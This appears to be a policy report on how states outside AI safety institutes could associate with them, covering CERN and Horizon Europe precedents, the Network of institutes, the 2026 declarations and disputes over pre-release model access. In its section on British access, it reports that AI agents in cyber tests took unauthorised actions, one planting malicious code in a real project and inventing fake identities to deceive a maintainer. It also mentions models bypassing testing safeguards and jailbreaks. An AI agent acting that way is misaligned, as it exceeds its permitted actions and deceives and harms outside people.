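# Association agreements for AI safety institutions: how non-member states could take part

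## What does it mean for a country to be associated with an international body without being a member?

An associated country takes part in the work of an international organisation or programme without being a member. It usually signs an agreement, makes a financial contribution, and gets some of the benefits of membership, though rarely a vote. The arrangement is common. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states and 11 Associate Member States, according to its *Our Member States*. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, had association agreements in force with 19 countries and territories by December 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *International Cooperation in Horizon Europe*. Japan joined them in July 2026.

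Governments could offer a similar status in the bodies that test the most capable AI models. Few countries belong to these bodies, though people almost everywhere use the models. No AI safety body appears to have signed an association agreement with an outside country, so evidence about what one should contain has to come from other fields, chiefly from Horizon Europe and CERN. There are limits to what an AI safety body can borrow from CERN, because it sometimes has good reason to keep its findings secret and a physics laboratory has little reason to.

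In this report, an "association agreement" is a binding agreement that gives a non-member defined rights and duties in a particular body or programme. The term has a broader meaning in EU diplomacy, where it also covers wide-ranging trade and political treaties with neighbouring countries.

### What membership bundles together

Full membership combines at least five things that an association agreement can include or leave out separately. A member votes on decisions, contributes to the budget, and receives information, including papers and discussions closed to everyone else. Its citizens, universities and companies can compete for the body's money and jobs, and its people can use the facilities. The budget contribution is a duty, but it belongs on the list because negotiators trade it against the four rights.

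In practice, formal status, money and access often do not go together. *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* (Hofmann, Andreska and colleagues, 2023) reports that China has been a permanent observer at the Organization of American States since 2004, and since 2015 has paid more each year than some full members, including Nicaragua and Panama. The current rules for Horizon Europe (European Union, 2025) let research teams from unassociated countries join projects but normally require them to cover their own costs. Conversely, a team in an associated country can win a grant but cannot do classified work at home unless its government and the EU have concluded a separate security agreement. This last case is probably the most instructive for AI safety, because the country negotiates access to sensitive information separately, after funding.

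Hofmann and colleagues found that organisations use words such as "observer" and "partner" inconsistently, so the name of a grade is a poor guide to what it involves. Observers at the African Union may attend public sessions and receive non-confidential documents, while CERN has usually given observer status to states that made large contributions to its infrastructure. Still, CERN has a clear set of grades, and the general pattern is roughly similar. A "contractual partner" here is a state or institute that signs up to a particular project and has no place in the governing bodies.

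| Grade | Vote | Contribution | Money and jobs | Facilities | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Yes | Full, by national income | Full eligibility | Full access | All governing meetings |
| Associate | No | Reduced | Reduced to match | Access to programmes | All but closed sessions |
| Observer | No | No fixed share | None by right | By separate agreement | Open sessions |
| Contractual partner | No | Whatever the contract specifies | None by right | The project concerned | The project concerned |
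| Outsider | No | None | None | None by right | Published material |

Horizon Europe partly departs from this pattern, because researchers in associated countries are eligible for grants much as researchers in EU member states are. The lower rows also include substantial cooperation. Around 45 non-member states, including the United States and China, have cooperation agreements with CERN.

### What AI safety institutes test, and why the results are sensitive

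An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI; some are now called a security institute or a centre. The UK founded the first in November 2023 within its science and technology ministry and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It tests models, carries out safety research, and shares information with governments, companies and the public, but does not regulate. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) says that it is not responsible for companies' release decisions and does not intend to certify any system as "safe". By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff had studied more than 30 leading systems.

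Those leading systems are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the definition is relative, the set keeps changing. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), UK AISI wrote that it chose to test systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss risky systems. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that on hacking tasks the leading models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) did about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, though it warned that this did not show whether they would catch up with the latest jumps in ability. An association agreement that listed the models it covered would be out of date within a year. A test result that reached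 an associated country six months late might describe abilities already present in models that anyone could download.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The cheapest kind is a long set of questions that software marks automatically. Other tests give the model tools and a task, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model and try to get past its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. In one such study, UK AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using the internet alone. The institute estimated in 2024 that its lightest round of tests took one to two weeks, including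 checks and write-up, and its most thorough took several weeks.

A model's score on a capability test depends heavily on how hard the testers worked to draw the ability out, through better instructions, extra training, or software tools attached to the model. In 2026 UK AISI showed that giving AI agents more computing power was enough to change their measured capability. A government therefore learns little from a score without an account of the method behind it.

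Handing over the method is riskier, though, and even the score can be sensitive. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London mainly considers what the British and American institutes should tell their partners. She argues that techniques for eliciting a dangerous ability could also help someone misuse the model, and that leaked results might steer rivals or malicious groups towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. For example, when the security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* leaves out the technical details because some of those flaws may remain in systems still in use.

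Commercial secrecy matters too, because developers share proprietary information with the institutes. Where no law requires them to cooperate, they may stop if that information spreads too widely. UK AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

All this changes what the five elements of membership would mean for an AI safety body. Members might vote on testing priorities or common standards. They could contribute staff or computing power as easily as cash, and eligibility for money and jobs would mean eligibility for research grants and secondments. Access to facilities is the hardest element to carry over. CERN owns its accelerators and can decide who uses them. The AI equivalent is pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it, and the developer owns the model. *International Institutions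 for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international AI Safety Project, with CERN and the ITER fusion experiment as precedents, and named model access as one of its key challenges. A body that can test a model only because a company agreed to it cannot promise its associates the same access without the company's further agreement.

### Which bodies can sign an association agreement

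An international body can sign a binding agreement only if it has the legal power to do so. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law, Singapore) defines a treaty as a written agreement under international law between states and intergovernmental organisations, or between such organisations, whatever its title. Whether an organisation can conclude one depends on its own rules, meaning its founding documents, the decisions its organs have taken under them, and its established practice. LegaCarta, a database of trade treaties, gives no date of entry into force for the convention, so the convention is more useful for its definitions than as binding law.

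CERN easily passes this test. Twelve states signed its founding convention in 1953, and a Council of member states makes its important decisions. In the recent case of Ireland's association, the Council concluded in December 2024 that Ireland met the criteria for associate status and authorised the Director-General to send standard terms and finalise an agreement. The draft went to Dublin in January 2025, as CERN's resolution records.

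Horizon Europe is a programme, with a budget and rules, and has no legal existence apart from the EU. A programme can still have associates so long as an organisation with treaty powers signs agreements on its behalf, as the EU does for Horizon Europe. In its agreement with the EU, for instance, Turkey undertakes to "participate as an associated country in and contribute to" all parts of the programme (European Union, 2022).

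The main international grouping of AI safety institutes has no such organisation behind it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, brings together institutes from nine countries and the EU (UK AISI, 2026). It grew out of the Seoul Statement, which governments issued at a summit in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and only suggested what cooperation "may include". Such a loose grouping can invite guests to its meetings, but it is hard to see how it could have legal obligations to an associated country, or how the country could hold it to a promise.

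Countries that want a firmer arrangement have so far sought it from individual institutes or their governments. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research and model access. UK AISI made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, and the UK issued a joint statement with Germany a month later. These partnerships are bilateral, and none creates a standing form of association that other countries could apply for. To offer one, governments would need to found a treaty body for AI safety or use an existing party with treaty powers, such as the EU or a national government acting for its own institute.

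### Why a body might want associates, and why a state might stop short of joining

The most obvious reason for a body to take associates is money. Australia has given about $680 million since 2007 to NATO's trust fund for the Afghan army, more than a fifth of the fund's total. Hofmann and colleagues point out that this let Australia monitor how the money was spent, but not set the priorities. Bodies also take associates for their expertise. India has contributed to the OECD's standards on taxation and corporate governance without being a member.

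For AI safety, the stronger argument for association may be wider coverage. British and American testing capacity is limited, and Thurnherr argues that more partners with access to shared methods could avoid duplicating work and help advance the field. Associates could also add testers who know languages and local conditions that the founding institutes know poorly. Wider agreement on standards would give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Association would also add legitimacy, because a warning about a model is easier to dismiss when it comes only from the governments whose companies build such models and their close allies.

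However, each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Hofmann and colleagues also expect organisations to avoid association in their first years, because associates can disrupt governing arrangements that are still new. Among their own cases, NATO waited about 41 years before it began association arrangements and the Organization of American States about 23, but the African Union, founded in 2002, had criteria for observers by 2005. Every AI safety institute is young, so their expectation would be a reason against early association, though these cases suggest it is not a very strong one.

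Some states cannot join an international body because of where they are or because existing members object. Others could join but decline, to protect their sovereignty or neutrality. Switzerland remained a permanent observer at the United Nations from 1946 to 2002 because of popular votes at home, and during that time it helped pay for UN programmes and sent medical teams and military observers. Other states want to observe an organisation closely or be seen in a particular group of countries. A government with no frontier developers in its country might reasonably want early warning of what new models can do without paying a full share or committing to a common position on regulation.

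An associated country takes part without a vote. The law governing Horizon Europe rules out any decision-making power for countries that associate on the terms the UK and Canada accepted. Much of the scholarship therefore treats associated states as passively accepting rules made by others. Hofmann and colleagues think this underrates them. One of their examples is Spain, which gives the African Union money on conditions it sets itself. Spanish became an official language of the African Union in 2003, although only one of its member states is officially Spanish-speaking.

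## Which AI safety bodies exist or are proposed, and which countries are outside them?

The Network still has the ten members that first met in November 2024. In the autumn of 2026, two other groups of governments issued declarations meant to bring more countries into AI safety work. Neither declaration has led to a new body so far, though one group has asked UN members to consider founding one.

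### How the Network began and changed

The Network dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The UK government announced the statement that day as a commitment by all of them to launch an international network of publicly backed institutes. In September, however, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last place rather than Germany or Italy, according to CSIS.

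The ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the Network as a "forum" and lists four areas of work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing, shared ways of interpreting the results, and inclusion. It qualifies each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members only "plan" or "intend" to do this work.

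As part of their work on inclusion, the Network's members plan to share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development, so that more people can take part in the science of AI safety. This is the closest thing the Network has to a policy on non-members, but it doesn't give them any status.

Over the next year the members' priorities diverged. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave national security and American competitiveness more weight in its mission (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). The UK had also renamed its institute. When the Network met in Vancouver, someone proposed renaming it too, and some members objected. The head of the South Korean institute described the dispute to Yoo (2025, *AI safety institutes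 remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*) and said the members had agreed to keep working together despite their differences.

The objections did not last. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name, which omits the word "safety", and the UK replaced the US as the group's leader, with the title of Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

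The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. They had just finished their first guidance document, on automated evaluations, and said they would turn to AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Whether another country can join

The mission statement contains no rule for admitting members, and it creates no budget, secretariat, legal personality or observer status. The announcements of the new name and of the Seoul meeting add none of these. No new members had joined by July 2026, when NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) listed the original ten.

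There is no written rule for admission, so the best evidence is what happened in 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement but were not admitted, and Kenya was admitted without having signed it. Countries did not need an institute to join. CSIS noted at the time that the inclusion of Australia, France and Kenya suggested that more institutes were on the way. India appears in Wählisch's list of countries with an institute but has never been a member. The founding governments seem to have made a political choice, which two US cabinet members announced.

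A country wanting to join now would probably have to persuade all or nearly all existing members. The evidence for this is thin, but a few objections were enough to delay the group's new name in 2025, and members are likely to care more about who joins than about the name.

The Network has no budget, so an associated country could not pay a reduced share of it, as CERN's associates do, and would have to contribute in kind. Current members appear to cover their own costs. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, for example, and the UK supplies the coordination.

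Outsiders already attend some of the Network's events. Companies and civil society groups took part in Seoul, and researchers and companies took part in San Diego.

### EU countries and the case of Germany

The European Commission's AI Office holds the EU's one place in the Network, and France also has its own. The other 26 EU countries take part only through the Commission, however much testing capacity they build.

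This may be enough for a small EU country with no institute, but it is less satisfactory for a country that has one. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, and developers may be more guarded with a regulator than with a scientific institute. The mission statement also has no rule on whether the AI Office may pass what it learns in the Network to national governments.

Germany is the clearest case of a country that is setting up an AI safety institute but does not belong to the international group of such institutes. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. Public interest grew with a debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, against the German financial system. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the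 decision carries out Germany's commitment in Seoul to support such institutes and the links between them. That commitment is part of the group's founding statement.

So far the German institute is what the government calls a "nucleus", split between two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers the security of advanced models, and the Federal Network Agency, a regulator, covers their safety. A ministry spokesperson reportedly confirmed in early August that the nucleus was working and already in contact with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office. The formal announcement came on 31 August.

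The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, and the government has promised the institute a broader remit in a second phase but has not set its limits. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the institute to focus on the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover subjects such as privacy and the use of AI in employment. The government intends the institute to have no regulatory powers. Four cities are competing to host it.

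Its permanent legal form is also unsettled. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a limited company owned by the federal government. Such a company could sign contracts with foreign institutes, but only the federal government could conclude a treaty on its behalf.

Germany's joint statements with the UK and France indicate that it wants the institute to join the Network. If the members agree, Germany will have its own place alongside the EU's, as France does, and will be the first country to join since 2024. Its admission would also be other candidates' first real evidence of how the Network treats a newcomer.

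### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The first of the autumn's declarations came from leaders who mostly have no place of their own in the Network. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, carries the names of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. (Some reports give 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.)

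The signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and on evaluations they trust. The request for access in every region is close to the case for association, although the signatories do not use that word.

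They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The wording is cautious, and the text, about a page long, does not cover the institution's membership, funding or powers. It is also unclear whether the institution would test models itself.

Because the request is addressed to all UN members, the signatories may have in mind a body that any state could join. Such a body would need association less than the Network does, because the only outsiders would be states that chose not to join. Association would become more useful if the founders limited full membership, for example to protect sensitive test results.

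The larger difficulty is that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. An institution without the US and China would have no authority over the home countries of most frontier developers. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency, so the UK's absence need not mean that it opposes the idea. The Call remains open to new signatories.

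### The Paris Declaration

The second text came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The French presidency's version is titled *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). That title is easy to confuse with September's Call, so the Dutch title, Paris Declaration, is more convenient.

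The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is dated one day later and names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The wording also differs slightly, as the French and Dutch versions include verification among the matters on which the signatories want urgent results and the Canadian version does not.

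Two commitments are directly relevant to countries outside the Network. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and to create a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They also recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions. Several of the governments endorsing the Network in this way are not members of it.

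The declaration sets no deadline for the repository and does not specify who will run it or who will decide which findings are sensitive. Even if the signatories build it quickly, it will be public, so an associated country would get nothing from it that an outsider did not. An association agreement would therefore have to offer access to at least some of the findings that the signatories hold back.

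The companies promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to build in ways to shut the models down. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them free to carry on as they do now. All the signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is the closest the text comes to proposing a new body.

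*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair on enforcement, since the signatories set no common limits on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. These absences resemble those in September.

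### How the signatories compare with the Network's members

The table sorts countries by whether they belong to the Network and which of the two texts they had signed, using the Finnish list of 21 September and the Dutch list of 10 November. The EU counts as a signatory of the Call because the Commission's president signed it.

| | Signed both | Call for Control only | Paris Declaration only | Neither |
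|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network members** | Canada | Australia, EU, Kenya, Singapore | France, Japan, UK | South Korea, US |
| **EU countries with no place of their own** | Finland, Netherlands | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Spain | None | The other 18, including Italy |
| **Countries outside both the Network and the EU** | Bahrain, Norway | Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, South Africa, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | Sierra Leone | All others, including China, India, Israel and Switzerland |

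Five of the Network's ten members supported the Call, which would lead to a new institution, and four signed the Paris Declaration, which relies on existing networks. Canada is the only member that signed both. These choices don't show a settled split, because governments often stay out of a declaration for reasons of timing or drafting, and both texts are still open. But a new institution that grew out of the Call would start with the support of only half the Network, and without the US and the UK, which have led the Network.

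Seventeen countries with no place of their own in the Network signed at least one of the texts, so there is clearly some demand outside it. Eight of them are EU countries, which already have an indirect link through the Commission and could follow Germany in asking for a place. The other nine have no link: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. These nine are the most likely candidates for association. Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Turkey are already associated with Horizon Europe, so their officials know what such an agreement involves.

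Signing a declaration requires little of a government. It shows that the government wants to be seen with the other signatories, and perhaps that it would like to see test results, but not that it would pay for them or accept rules on keeping them secret.

### Which of these bodies could sign an association agreement

The Network cannot currently sign an association agreement because it has no founding treaty. The Paris Declaration did not create an organisation either. The institution suggested in the Call, or the more ambitious proposed "CERN for AI", could sign agreements if its founders gave it that power, but neither exists.

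One new AI body does have the right general form. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Whether it could take associates depends on the terms of its founding agreement and on when that agreement takes effect. It also differs in kind from the Network. Its declared purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, and Xinhua's account does not mention model testing, so it may have no evaluation results to share.

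The UK, a member of the Network, has gone some way towards an agreement with Norway, which is outside it. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. A statement of intent does not normally bind either side, so it falls short of an association agreement, but the two governments could turn part of it into one.

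The EU already signs association agreements for Horizon Europe, and it could in principle offer a country such as Norway a defined role in the AI Office's work. That would give Norway no rights in the Network, because the EU is one of ten members and cannot make commitments for the others.

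## Who decides today which governments may test a frontier model?

The company that builds a frontier model usually chooses which governments may test it before release, and its home government can overrule that choice. Washington did so openly in 2026. In June it cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. In September the press learned that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October, but UK AISI still has no legal right to the access it regained.

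### Whose consent a tester needs

To test a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps to itself, before its public release, an institute needs the developer's agreement, and the developer's home government must not forbid the sharing. The institute must also accept the developer's conditions on what it may do and publish. Consent matters less after release, and not at all once the developer has put the weights online.

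| What a government wants to test | Who can refuse | What its testers get |
|---|---|---|
| A model with downloadable weights | Nobody, after release | The whole model, with safeguards they can remove |
| The public version of a closed model | The developer and its home government | The model as customers use it, safeguards on |
| A closed model before release | The developer and its home government | Whatever the developer agrees to provide |

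Pre-release access has been very useful to UK AISI. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with configurations unavailable to the public and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers looked for ways past early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. UK AISI has also tested models with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. An institute that has to wait for the launch can still find problems, but only once the model is available to users.

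### The June restrictions

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Participation was voluntary, but ten days later the government used a compulsory power.

On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was then the company's most capable model and was open only to vetted organisations. Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, had gone on general release that same week, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both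 models off for all customers to comply.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and argued that the technique it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks and, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to take them seriously. UK AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the directive as worded then barred its foreign staff from the model.

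Lutnick began restoring access on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later the Commerce Department lifted all the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists Lutnick's conditions, which included cooperating with the government on protocols for future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

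OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was choosing which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews.com republished the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company that has just lost its main product for over two weeks has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

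The administration also reduced what other countries could learn from American tests. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), published on 10 June, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department, evidently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The instruction would not in itself stop CAISI from sending results privately to partner institutes, but a country without such a partnership would get none. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the rules for the voluntary reviews in August and had not released them by September, so a foreign government could not look up when it would be allowed to test a model.

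### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. The Financial Times reported this the following week and described it as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

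The change may have had an innocent explanation. In August UK AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 cyber test runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. A restricted release does not explain the change, because, as Ticong points out, Mythos 5 had also been open only to selected American organisations and UK AISI had still been allowed to test it.

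On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to include these models.

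The request may not explain the case of Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it does, but dates the White House's order to September. The model came out on 1 September, so the order may have followed the release. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. A senior administration official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which would mean the policy predated the release and make the link more plausible.

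On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision after private lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not answered Reuters' requests for comment when The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) appeared the next day. Commentators have since put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report, but it lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

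The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes did not prevent any of this, and no one has reported that it provided the remedy. The White House changed its mind after a minister lobbied it. Few of the countries that might want to associate with an AI safety body could count on the same result.

### Why Washington wanted to go first

The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to attackers until someone repairs those flaws, so there is a case for limiting who holds it in the meantime. The US also has an interest in hearing first about dangers in products made by American companies. In June the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons.

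The argument supports a short head start better than it supports the actual delay, since UK AISI still did not have Mythos 5.1 in late September, more than three weeks after selected American organisations had begun using it. A thief is also more likely to get a model from the company that made it than from UK AISI. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

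Shutting out UK AISI also has a downside for the US. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, American officials were giving up a second opinion from the stronger team.

Testing in sequence can exclude the second government, even if no one intends it. If a US review takes the full 30 days and UK AISI can start its tests only afterwards, the developer must either postpone its release or go ahead without the British results. Commercial pressure makes the latter more likely. Testing at the same time would solve the problem, but the US would lose its head start.

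Some observers doubt that security was the only motive. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. On that view, the October reversal is unlikely to last. McBride called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

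### Who can compel access

UK AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model. It depends on developers' goodwill, and only new legislation would change that, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory.

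Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A developer that wants to sell in Europe therefore cannot simply refuse an evaluation, although it can in the UK.

These powers are weaker before release, which is when UK AISI does its most useful work. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have to wait for the launch. Its leverage also depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. An export directive like June's would remove the model from the European market anyway, leaving the Commission with nothing to threaten. If Washington forbade a company to share a model that Brussels had demanded, the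 company would probably obey Washington and accept the loss of European sales.

The EU has had to negotiate for access too. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and at that point did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA lacks the Commission's powers under the Act, so its experience is only a partial guide to what the AI Office could obtain.

A legal power to make developers allow testing would be of little help to an associated country unless the body holding that power agreed to use it on the country's behalf. The Commission's powers exist to enforce EU law. A country outside the EU could pass a similar law, but a developer might leave a small country's market rather than give the government access to an unreleased model.

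### What developers let evaluators publish

Developers also control part of what testers can tell others. The most detailed public arrangements are with private evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use Anthropic's internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions.

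Anthropic reasons that outside evaluators can see material too sensitive to publish, such as details of computing power and training, and then publish their evidence and conclusions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with four outside research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay request is weaker than a veto, but a finding published several weeks late may be of little use to a government deciding how to respond to a new model.

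Some redactions matter more than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers who cannot see the missing passages. In November, however, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

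Government institutes work under their own agreements, which may be stricter or looser than a nonprofit's. But a developer that asks a nonprofit for redactions is unlikely to let a government institute freely share the same material with associated countries.

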